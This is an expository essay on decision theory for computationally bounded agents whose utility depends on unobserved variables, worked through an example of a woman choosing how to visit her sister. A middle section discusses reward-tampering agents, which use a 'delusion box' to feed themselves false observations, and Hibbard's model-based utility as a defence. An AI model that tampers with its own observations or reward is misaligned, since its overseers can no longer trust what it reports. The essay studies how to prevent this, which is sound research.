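# Choosing with limited computation when utility depends on latent variables

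## The agent, its world model and the cost of evaluating everything

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that has beliefs and preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a robot. The standard rule is expected-utility maximisation. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the largest sum.

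Real agents don't fit this rule well. They care about things they never observe, such as whether a relative is really happy, and about far more things than they have time to think about. Taken literally, the rule would require them to think about everything they care about at every choice. How such agents can still choose well is a question for decision theory and for agent foundations, a neighbouring field that studies how agents that are physically part of the world reason and choose.

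### Ana's choice

Ana is about to visit her sister and can go by train or by car. Her sister is more likely to be glad of the visit if Ana arrives on time. Rain would slow the car but not the train. The train costs a little more. Ana also cares about strangers in general, including one who lives in Mumbai.

Her world model is her internal representation of how the variables in this situation depend on one another and on what she does. A variable is anything that can take one of several values. Besides her choice, A, the model contains four yes/no variables:

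| Variable | What it depends on | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| R: it rains | nothing else in the model | 0.4 |
| T: Ana arrives on time | her choice, and the rain if she drives | 0.9 by train; by car, 0.7 in rain and 0.95 if dry |
| G: her sister is glad | whether Ana is on time | 0.8 if on time, 0.3 if not |
| M: the stranger in Mumbai is well | nothing else in the model | p, which Ana has never tried to estimate |

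Ana's utility is u = 10G + wM if she takes the car and u = 10G + wM − 0.20 if she takes the train, where G is 1 if her sister is glad and 0 if not, M is 1 if the stranger is well and 0 if not, and w is the amount the stranger's being well adds to her utility. She is more likely to be on time by car if the day is dry and by train if it rains, and the train carries the 0.20 penalty in either weather, so neither option is obviously better.

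Ana can see whether it rains and check a clock to find out whether she is late, but she has to infer her sister's gladness from facial expression and tone of voice. A variable is latent if the agent infers it and does not directly observe it, so G and M are both latent. The 10 units are assigned to the gladness itself because Ana wants her sister to be glad, not just to smile politely.

The word "latent" also has another use. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a latent common cause is one that the modeller has left out of the set of variables. Ana's latent variables are in her model, but she cannot observe them.

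### Actions as interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of a model like Ana's. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and the arrows never form a loop. In Ana's graph, arrows run from A and R to T and from T to G, and no arrow connects to M.

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing into it, and each variable comes with a probability distribution that depends only on its parents. A complete state of the model gives every variable a value. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the probability of such a state as a product with one factor per variable:

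P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

An action enters the model as an intervention. The agent sets a variable to some value, and whatever normally determines that variable stops mattering. The encyclopedia's illustration is a gas grill, on which the gas level and the igniter normally determine the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame directly. The meat cooks according to the new flame, while the gas level stays where it was. In the formula, the intervention do(xⱼ = b) removes the factor for xⱼ and puts b wherever xⱼ appears as a parent of something else. For Ana this gives

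P(r, t, g, m | do(a)) = P(r) × P(t | a, r) × P(g | t) × P(m).

Take the state in which she drives, it rains, she is nevertheless on time, her sister is glad and the stranger is well. Its probability, given that she drives, is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × p, or 0.224p, and its utility is 10 + w. Full expected-utility maximisation repeats this for every state x and takes the action a with the highest value of

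E[u(X) | do(a)] = Σₓ P(x | do(a)) u(x),

where X stands for all the variables in the model together. Everitt and colleagues define utility more narrowly, on the percept that the agent receives from its environment. Letting u range over all of X allows Ana to value something that she will never perceive.

The do(a) in the formula matters because an action can be a symptom as well as a cause. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine, but bananas do not cause her migraines. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20. If she treats eating a banana as an intervention, she cuts the arrow from the deficiency to the eating, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats one. Her expected utility is then −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without it,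 so she should eat the banana. If she instead treated eating it as evidence about her condition, the probability of a migraine would be about 0.65 with the banana and 0.12 without it. Her expected utilities would then be about −12 and −2.4, and she would wrongly abstain.

The rule that uses do(a) is causal decision theory, and the rule that uses ordinary conditional probability is evidential decision theory. Philosophers have not settled which is right. Newcomb's problem is the standard objection to causal decision theory. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already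 inside them, but agents who follow it usually find the closed box empty. The dispute doesn't affect Ana because no arrow runs into her choice, which means that conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same probabilities.

One might also object that hardly anyone has an explicit causal model and utility function. *Subjective Causality* (2024) partly answers this with a representation theorem. If a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, then there is a causal model, with a probability and a utility, relative to which she prefers one action to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. The paper also shows when her preferences determine that model uniquely. Utility here attaches directly to the outcome of the intervention, much as Ana's does. The theorem describes the pattern of a person's preferences but not how she arrives at them.

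### What brute force costs

A Bayesian agent holds probabilities, revises them on evidence and maximises expected utility. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) describe how they think most people picture such an agent. The imagined agent lists every possible state of the world and gives each a probability. When it observes something, it revises the probability of every state. To choose, it works out the utility of each action in each state, averages those utilities weighted by probability, and picks the action with the highest average.

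Ana could do this by hand. Four yes/no variables have 2⁴ = 16 joint states, so her two options need 32 terms in total. But each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of terms, and Ana cares about more than her sister and one stranger. Another 36 variables (her father's health, the state of her roof, a few dozen more strangers) bring the total to n = 40, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, states for each option. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need eighteen minutes per option. With 50 variables it would need thirteen days, and with 100 about 40 trillion years.

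Schwarz's *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, also estimates how much an agent would have to store. A robot with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions, which Schwarz calls an absurdly small number, would need a probability and a utility for each of 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, or over two quadrillion records. Planning over time makes this harder, because if the world can be in any of 100 states at each moment, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories of just ten moments.

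The causal graph helps with part of this problem. Ana's model needs seven probabilities: one for rain, three for punctuality, two for gladness and one for the stranger. A separate table of all sixteen states for each option would need thirty. Wentworth and Lorell point out that as long as each variable has few parents, the space a graph takes up grows in proportion to the size of the world it describes, while the space for the full table grows exponentially. They add that even the graph is too big for an agent living in that world to store directly. A compact graph also doesn't guarantee that questions about it can be answered with little computation.

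The storage limit is partly a matter of principle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than it. An exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head." Adding memory does not help, because the memory is also part of the world she has to model.

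A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, which could be quite short to write down, and still be able to derive only a few of their consequences, very approximately. An agent is therefore limited both in what it can store and in what it can work out from what it has stored. Either limit is enough to rule out the brute-force agent in any sizable world.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities, seems to have anticipated some of this. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, where the decision maker can examine in advance the implications of anything she might later learn. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians have dropped this restriction, and he denies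 that Bayesian decision theory is the only rational way to choose in every situation. The count of computational steps does not by itself establish that conclusion, because it applies to only one way of following the rule. But Binmore also bases his case on events whose implications the agent had not adequately explored beforehand, and on discoveries that change the set of possibilities she reasons with. Computing the same sum in fewer steps would not solve either problem.

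### Judging a choice and making one

In ethics, critics of act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, objected that the calculation was hard to carry out in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that the critics were confusing an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, accept the distinction and add that people can rarely turn a criterion of rightness directly into a procedure they could carry out.

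Schwarz applies the same distinction to expected utility. The principle specifies which acts an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires, but places no condition on how it chooses them. For instance, a fielder can catch a ball without computing its path. Schwarz borrows the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that the fielder only needs to keep moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range, which leads the fielder to where the ball comes down.

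Wentworth and Lorell's essay depends on this distinction. They accept the usual definition of a Bayesian agent as one that behaves as the brute-force agent would. But they picture its insides differently, as many small causal models that the agent reuses and connects, most of which it leaves alone during any one decision. They think that people who focus on the brute-force insides wrongly conclude that a Bayesian account cannot accommodate features of real agents, including humans.

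A criterion is not much use to a bounded agent (one whose time, memory or number of computing steps is limited) without a workable procedure for applying it. Schwarz himself acknowledges that an agent that always picks the best act without calculating would seem to be doing so by luck. He also gives an example in which no ordinary procedure succeeds. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic you already accept, so by the criterion it is the best thing to say, but hardly anyone will say it. We therefore need an argument to show that a procedure that uses little computation matches full expected-utility maximisation, and the argument may work for ordering lunch but not for factoring.

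Writers on bounded rationality disagree about whether an act is rational when a sensible procedure leads to the wrong one. Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it was the outcome of appropriate deliberation, and most of his successors have counted an act as rational if the method that produced it was. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, argues that the act and the method should be judged separately. His example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of the conference, has three stars and comes with breakfast. This traveller may pass up an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and end up in a barely adequate one near the top of the price range. For Thorstad, the booking was irrational because another room had higher expected utility, but the method may still have been the best one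 to use, because the effort of deliberating matters when comparing methods but not when comparing rooms.

Thorstad's way of judging is more useful for comparing shortcuts because the standard for the act stays fixed while the methods vary. Suppose Ana glances at the sky and picks the worse option. It may still have been reasonable to do no more than glance. Her regret is the difference in expected utility between the best option and the one she chose. If it is zero, her glance did as well on this decision as a sum over a trillion states.

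## Utility defined over variables the agent cannot observe

Ana's utility function assigns 10 units to her sister's gladness, which Ana can only infer. According to Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, people until the early 20th century mostly understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the agent's own pleasure and freedom from pain. On that reading, the 10 units would instead depend on how Ana herself feels about the visit.

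A utility function is defined over latent variables when at least one of its inputs is latent. If x is a complete state of the model, u(x) is a number whether or not the agent ever learns that x is the actual state.

### Four things utility could depend on

Add one observable variable to Ana's model, namely whether her sister smiles, and leave the fare and the stranger in Mumbai aside for now. Ana's 10 units could then attach to any of four things:

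| Input to utility | Ana's utility |
|---|---|
| A latent variable | 10 if her sister is glad, 0 if not |
| An observation | 10 if her sister smiles, 0 if not |
| Ana's own estimate | 10 times the probability that Ana ends up giving to her sister's being glad |
| A complete physical state | 10 if the world's particles are arranged in one of the ways that amount to a glad sister, 0 if not |

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly sorts agents by what they value. An agent that values observations might build a perfect virtual reality, and one that values its own internal states might want only inner peace. Some agents value their own actions, and many have mixed utilities. Ana's utility is mixed because the 0.20 penalty applies to her action of taking the train. The classification also allows for people who would happily plug into a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, so Ana's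 kind of utility is common but not universal.

Ana's sister sometimes fakes a smile, so valuing her smiles and valuing her gladness can lead to different choices. Suppose she smiles with probability 0.95 when she is glad and 0.4 when she is not. If Ana comes alone by train, her sister is glad with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 and smiles with probability about 0.81. If Ana also brings her sister's mother-in-law, her sister is certain to smile but is glad with probability only 0.5. Ana values gladness, so she goes alone and expects 7.5 units instead of 5. If she valued smiles, she would bring the mother-in-law and expect 10 units instead of 8.1.

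It is harder to tell valuing gladness from valuing one's own estimate of it. Ana knows that a smile in front of the mother-in-law means nothing, so she would still put the probability of gladness at 0.5 after seeing one. More generally, if G is her sister's gladness and o is whatever Ana might observe after action a, then

Σₒ P(o | do(a)) P(G = 1 | o, do(a)) = P(G = 1 | do(a)).

Ana's later estimate, averaged over everything she might see, equals her present one. So the two utilities favor the same action as long as Ana will revise her beliefs with the model she now uses to plan. This can fail when an action interferes with that revision. Suppose a hypnotist offers to leave Ana certain that her sister is glad, with no memory of the session. If Ana valued her own estimate, she would expect the full 10 units. Since she values her sister's gladness, the session adds nothing to her expected 7.5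 units, and she has no reason to pay for it.

An agent may also be unable to observe what it cares about even when nobody is faking the evidence. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes wanting someone who went missing ten years ago to live out a happy life, though he may never find out whether they did. A utility function over observations must rate a happy life and an unhappy one equally if the agent would observe the same things either way. Wentworth also values the happiness of people he will never meet or think about. This is a problem for utility over estimates, because the agent may have no estimate. Ana has never tried to estimate p, the probability that the stranger in Mumbai is well, but her utility still depends on whether he is.

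A utility over complete physical states gets all of these cases right, since a glad sister and a sister pretending to be glad are different arrangements of matter. But as Wentworth points out, people had values before anyone knew what quantum fields were. A medieval farmer could want her sister to be glad without knowing what arrangement of particles that would take. Even if her utility was a function of the physical state, she didn't know which function. It might serve as a criterion for judging her choices, but she could not have used it to make them. A utility over latents is defined in the terms she already thought in. The drawback is that some of those terms may match nothing outside her model, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

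### Choosing without ever learning the result

Ana doesn't need to know whether her sister will be glad in order to choose. For the gladness part of her utility, the calculation is

E[10G | do(a)] = 10 × P(G = 1 | do(a)),

which uses only a probability. Nor does the answer have to arrive later. If Ana goes alone and her sister smiles, the probability of gladness rises from 0.75 to about 0.88, and Ana's estimate of this part of her utility rises from 7.5 to about 8.8. The true figure is either 10 or 0, and she may never learn which. Ana can be confident that she chose well given her beliefs and still not know how well things turned out.

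Most work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, assumes that the agent sees each reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that cannot always see their rewards. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to an anti-malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She usually won't see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

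One could try to get rid of the unseen reward by replacing it with the agent's current expectation of it. Kosoy shows that this leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged but can hide how much the agent loses through ignorance. Imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One of them always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, the agent gives each button an even chance of being the good one, and nothing it observes will ever tell it which is which. Each press has an expected reward of 1/2. Someone who knew the right button would earn 1 every time, so the agent falls behind by an average of 1/2 per press, forever. If we replace the reward with the agent's expectation, both buttons pay exactly 1/2 and the shortfall disappears from the books. (Kosoy calls this shortfall regret too, but measures it against someone who knows the true environment, not against the best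 option by the agent's own probabilities.)

Kosoy's remedy lets rewards depend only on differences that could show up in what the agent observes. For any such reward, some experiment would give an unbiased estimate, though the experiment may require a lot of resources or spoil the thing it measures. The example of Ana's sister meets this condition, since Ana could ask her. But the restriction excludes some reasonable preferences. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that should step in front of a bullet if that would save its client. If every future in which the robot is destroyed looks the same to it, all of those futures must get the same reward, whether or not the client survives. A utility over latent variables can distinguish between them, although the robot would never learn from experience whether sacrificing itself saves the client.

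### Binding utility to a learned model

Ana's model included a variable for gladness from the start. An agent that has to learn its model from experience cannot start with a utility over that model's variables, because they don't exist yet. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way around this. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with whatever it likes. An agent rewarded through its observations can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and suppose that the agent would average 0.8 without using it. Trying the box is then worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Trying it is better once P exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise P by exploring.

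Hibbard noticed that he was not like this himself. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight. He believed that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy, and he would have avoided any delusion that stopped him from keeping track of them. His construction gives an artificial agent the same kind of motive in two steps. First, the agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, where shorter programs get a higher prior probability:

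q* = the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q)

Then it averages utility over the possible histories z of that program's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q*) u(h, z)

The internal states are latent variables, and the second formula is the same kind of average that Ana takes over her sister's gladness.

Hibbard's main example is a tiny world with three hidden yes/no variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is "yes" if exactly one of the previous r and v was "yes", except that it flips with probability 0.01. The agent sees s and v but not r. It also has a delusion box, a switch that makes it see any two values it chooses.

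The agent spends a training period learning how the world works. Apart from the occasional flip, the two values it sees usually follow a repeating sequence of seven combinations. Two yes/no variables have only four possible states, so they cannot produce this sequence alone. The sequence also usually resumes at the right place after the agent turns its switch on and off again. The shortest explanation therefore includes a third variable in the environment, which the agent adds to its model.

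The designer wrote the utility function before training, so it could not mention r by name. Instead, utility is 1 whenever the agent's guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. After training, that description picks out r in the learned model, so utility depends on guessing r. Because r is always the previous s, an agent that leaves the box off knows r for certain and gets 1 at every step. An agent that switches the box on has to predict r from old information while the random flips accumulate. After about 70 steps, its best guess is right about 72% of the time, and its accuracy keeps falling towards 50%. The box's appealing observations add no utility, so the agent leaves it off.

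In a second example, Hibbard defines utility over a variable that the agent can observe directly. The agent must predict the variable one step ahead, which it can do with certainty on three steps out of four and must guess on the other. Its average utility is 0.875 with its senses working and 0.5 with the delusion box on. The agent therefore avoids the box because its utility is defined over a variable in its model, whether or not that variable is hidden.

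Hibbard argues more generally that such agents won't delude themselves because they need accurate estimates of the environment to maximise utility. This holds in his examples because the agent's utility there depends on guessing correctly, but it doesn't hold for every utility over latents. If nothing Ana does after the visit can affect whether her sister is glad, then by the averaging formula above, studying her sister's face adds nothing to Ana's expected utility. Ana has no reason to fool herself, but she also has no reason to look unless a later choice depends on what she sees. Hibbard notes a related exception in a world without random flips, where an agent that had learned the model could predict everything and would place no extra value on continuing to observe.

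His proof also keeps the learned model fixed while the agent compares futures. This matters because the agent infers the model from its history, so a utility based on the model has to be a function of the entire history, as Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). If the model were not fixed and the agent judged each future by the model it would hold in that future, it could again gain by feeding itself false evidence, as Ana could by going to the hypnotist if she valued her own estimate.

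The construction also requires the designer to know enough about the world to write a description that fits exactly one variable in a model nobody has seen yet. If it fits none, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Training must also produce a good model, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best program, so in practice the agent must use an approximation. Hibbard acknowledges most of these limits and says he is offering examples, not a proof covering a broad class of agents. The examples show that an agent can pursue something it never observes without having an incentive to fake the evidence for it.

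### Doing without complete worlds

So far utility has been a function of complete states, whether of the universe or of a model. Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces it through a difficulty in Savage's theory, which assigns utility to outcomes and probability to separate states of the world. Savage's outcomes have to include everything that matters to their value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" must become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If it also matters whether a friend shares the drink, the outcome has to mention the friend.

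Jeffrey assigns both probability and desirability to propositions, which can be as vague or as detailed as the agent likes. If p₁, …, pₙ are mutually exclusive ways for a proposition p to be true, and cover all of them, then

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

If we still set aside the fare and the stranger, the proposition that Ana visits by train divides into two cases. In one her sister is glad, with a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.75, and in the other she is not, with a desirability of 0. The weighted average is 7.5, as before. Ana might divide the glad case further, into one where her sister asks her to stay for dinner (desirability 11, probability 0.6) and one where she doesn't (desirability 8.5, probability 0.4). These average to 10, so her numbers are coherent, and she could have assigned the 10 without thinking about dinner. There need not be a finest level of description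 at which the dividing stops.

Jeffrey's equation uses ordinary conditional probability instead of do(a), so it treats an act as evidence. This makes no difference in Ana's case, but Cheryl would give up bananas if she followed the equation. Preferences also determine beliefs less precisely in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit some pair of desirability and probability functions. But the same preferences can also fit a second pair, and the two probability functions may even differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

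Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's approach to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and some program can compute a world's utility to any accuracy from a description of that world. If the agent cares about beauty, the function has to identify beauty from an arrangement of quarks. Demski would instead start from the agent's standpoint, where the agent infers both tables and quarks from experience.

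He illustrates the computability problem with a button that you can press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history day by day can never report −10, because after any number of days without a press, one might still come. An agent can still have sensible expectations about the button. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to the button never being pressed, 1/4 to a press on day one, 1/8 to day two, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and about −7.8 after three. These values are easy to calculate, although no program computes the utility of every complete history.

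A critical review beneath Demski's essay shows that this does not always work. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. The probability of any pattern of presses over a finite number of days is computable, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, a number that no program can compute. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities. Demski replied that he had combined separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration. I think the objection doesn't affect his point that an agent can hold beliefs and preferences about events without first defining complete worlds, since that point doesn't depend on the button example.

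The views differ in what the agent must compute. Reductive utility requires a procedure that turns a complete description of the universe into a number. Hibbard's agent has to search for a good model and then sum over the model's internal histories. This task is finite for the kinds of model he recommends, but it can be enormous. Jeffrey's agent needs probabilities and desirabilities only for the propositions it considers, but Demski grants that keeping them coherent, as they must be, can be very hard. The last two views are compatible for Ana, because a state of her model is just a fairly detailed proposition about her sister, the weather and so on, with no reference to quarks.

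### When the agent replaces its model

A utility defined in the terms of a model can lose its meaning when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

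De Blanc proposes translating states of the agent's new model into states of its old one. The agent gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find this translation, the agent also constructs one from old states to new, and adjusts both until each model's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will sense, when translated, match the other's as closely as possible.

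He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second cell, and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, which is what most people would expect.

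The result looks less natural for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The middle cell gets this value because it behaves about as much like one old cell as the other, even though nothing in the agent's original goal implied that it was half as good.

This points to a limit of any translation based on prediction alone. Wentworth and Lorell observe in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* that one person can model the rolls of a die as depending on an unknown bias, while another models only the rolls and their complicated correlations, and both will make the same predictions. A gambler who wants the die to be fair has a utility over the bias. If he adopted the second model, he would predict just as well, but the variable his utility was defined over would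 be gone, and he would have to decide which pattern of rolls to count as a fair die.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. When the model changes, Hibbard's agent can match its original description to the new model, provided that something there still fits. Kosoy avoids translation by defining rewards through observable consequences, which mean the same thing in every model, but this brings back the trouble with the bodyguard. Demski's reviewer agrees with him that the problem is real but thinks that Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it does not specify the language of the propositions or how their desirabilities should change with evidence. De Blanc suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values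 when their own models change.

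## World models that are worked out only where a question requires it

Ana is a small part of the world she cares about, so she can't store a complete description of it. Programmers face a similar problem when they want to represent an infinite list in finite memory, and their solution also works for world models.

### An infinite list in finite memory

In the programming language Haskell, you can define the infinite list of square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16, ...). The computer stores a rule for producing the list and applies it only as far as it has to. If the program prints the third item, the computer works out the squares up to 9 and stops. Computing a quantity only when another computation needs it is called lazy evaluation. Most languages are eager, meaning they compute a value as soon as the program defines it, so they would try to compute the whole list and never reach the print step. Laziness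 doesn't help if you want the sum of the whole list, because the sum depends on every item.

The items in an infinite list can also be random. *LazyHMC* (Crăciun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program that draws a number between 0 and 1, makes another list in the same way, and puts the number at the front. Taken literally, the second step would never end, but Haskell draws each number only when something reads it. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (Dash, Kaddar and colleagues, 2022) proves that such shortcuts give the right probabilities. For example, reading the 5th and 90th items of the infinite list is equivalent to drawing two random numbers without making a list. The proof relies on the rule that you can delete a random draw without changing anything else if nothing reads its result.

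The same rule holds in Ana's model. The probability that her sister is glad if Ana takes the train is a sum over all values of the other variables. In that sum, the variable M for the stranger in Mumbai contributes the factor P(M = 1) + P(M = 0) = p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is, so Ana can answer the question without estimating p.

A generator is a short program that defines a large or infinite set of random variables. An agent can store a generator as its world model and query it, for example for the probability of one variable given an action. To answer a query, the agent works out only the variables that the query requires.

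### A causal model written as a program

Wentworth's essay *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* illustrates this with a made-up lazy language called Clunc. A Clunc program is a set of named variables, each with a rule for computing it from other variables or from a random draw. In a program called `quad`, `x` is 4, `constant` is 3, `linear` is 2`x` + `constant`, and `result` is `x`² + `linear`. Querying `result` gives 16 + 11 = 27.

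An intervention makes a modified copy of the program. For example, do(quad, x = 2) sets x to 2 and keeps every other rule, so linear becomes 7 and result becomes 11. You can override any variable. The intervention do(quad, linear = 0) gives a result of 16 and ignores the old rule for linear, just as the intervention formula for Ana's model drops the factor for the variable she sets. The original program stays the same, so an agent can examine several possible actions without changing its model of how things are.

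A program can also refer to copies of itself. Wentworth's example computes factorials (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1) with four variables:

| Variable | Rule |
|---|---|
| n | 4, unless an intervention sets it to something else |
| base_result | 1 |
| recurse_result | the result of a copy of the program in which n is one smaller |
| result | base_result if n is 0, and otherwise n times recurse_result |

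Suppose we query the result of do(factorial, n = 3). The rule for result first checks n. Since n is 3, it needs recurse_result, which needs the result of the copy with n = 2, and so on down to the copy with n = 0. There the rule uses base_result, and the answers pass back up as 1, 1, 2 and 6.

| Copy | Expanded | Never expanded |
|---|---|---|
| n = 3, n = 2 and n = 1 | n, recurse_result, result | base_result |
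| n = 0 | n, base_result, result | recurse_result |
| n = −1, −2, −3, … | nothing | all four variables |

The query expands only twelve of infinitely many variables. Eager evaluation would also compute recurse_result in the copy with n = 0, which needs the copy with n = −1, and so on without end. Nothing in this program is random, but any rule could include a random draw, so a few lines can represent an infinite causal graph.

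Ana could write her own model like this, with one program for the visit and another that describes stranger number n and refers to a copy of itself for stranger number n + 1. If she asks how likely her sister is to be glad if Ana takes the train, the computer has to work out G, which depends on T, which depends on Ana's choice. The rule for T uses the weather, R, only if she drives, so the computer never expands R. It doesn't expand any of the strangers either. If she asks the same question about the car, it also expands R.

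The essay's larger example is a circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers. Wentworth describes one kind of electronic gate (NAND) once and reuses it. Four NAND gates make an XOR gate. Two XOR gates and three more NAND gates make a full adder, which adds one column and passes a carry to the next. The full circuit has 352 NAND gates, all described by a few small programs. A query expands only the gates needed for the requested digit. The lowest digit of the sum needs 8 gates, while the highest needs 225 because it depends on the carry from every column below it.

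### What counts as a cause in a program

Probabilistic programming languages work on the same principle, as a commenter on Wentworth's essay points out. A statistician provides her data and a program that makes random choices, and a general-purpose algorithm computes the probabilities she wants.

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* shows exactly how such a program can also be a causal model. The program acts on infinitely many variables, and an intervention rewrites the program to hold some of those variables at fixed values throughout the run. One variable directly causes another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, can change the second or its probability.

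Icard imagines a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts one step ahead and advances one step at a time. The hare stays where it is with probability 3/4, and otherwise jumps between one and seven steps. Their positions over time form two infinite chains of variables. The hare has about a 0.36 chance of catching up by time 2, which falls to about 0.21 if we intervene to put it one step from its start at time 1. We can calculate both probabilities without working out any positions after time 2. But no fixed number of time steps is enough to find out whether the hare ever catches up. It eventually will with probability 1, but if the tortoise were even slightly faster, a program that simulated the race until the hare caught up would have some chance of running forever.

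A program also doesn't have to specify in advance how many things exist. In another of Icard's examples, a program draws the number of students at an exam and then creates variables for that many students. To ask whether everyone would still have a pencil if five more students had come, we add five to that number. Ana can likewise care about strangers without knowing how many there are.

Icard proves that no general procedure can decide whether one variable directly causes another. If there is an influence, a search through pairs of interventions will eventually find it, but if there isn't, the search may never end. So an agent can't always list the irrelevant variables before it starts, but it can still answer many queries without such a list, because running the program lazily means expanding only what the run uses.

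### Stopping before the answer is complete

Some queries could lead to an unlimited number of variables. *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that builds a random list of letters, where the query is the probability that the list contains a "b". At each step, the list has a 50% chance of ending, a 30% chance of gaining an "a" and a 20% chance of gaining a "b".

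Their method expands the program to a limited depth and tracks how much probability remains unresolved. After the first letter, there is a 0.2 chance that the list contains a "b", a 0.5 chance that it has ended without one, and a 0.3 chance that the question is still open, so the answer lies between 0.2 and 0.5. After two letters the range is 0.26 to 0.35, and after five it is about 0.285 to 0.287. The exact answer is 2/7. An agent that needed to know only whether the answer was below one half could have stopped after the first letter.

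Pfeffer and colleagues tested the method on a model that moves at random between 15 states and gives off an ambiguous signal at each step. The task was to find the probability of reaching the top state before the bottom one, given the first ten signals. At a depth of 40, the method took less than a second to produce upper and lower bounds that were 0.0072 apart. A standard sampling method still had an error of 0.047 after about an hour.

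The bounds don't always converge. If each variable in an infinite chain is a copy of the one before, the range stays at 0 to 1 at every depth of expansion. The guarantee that the range never widens assumes that further expansion reaches no new evidence, since new evidence could change the answer. In a test on randomly generated sentences, computing the probabilities took much longer than expanding the program.

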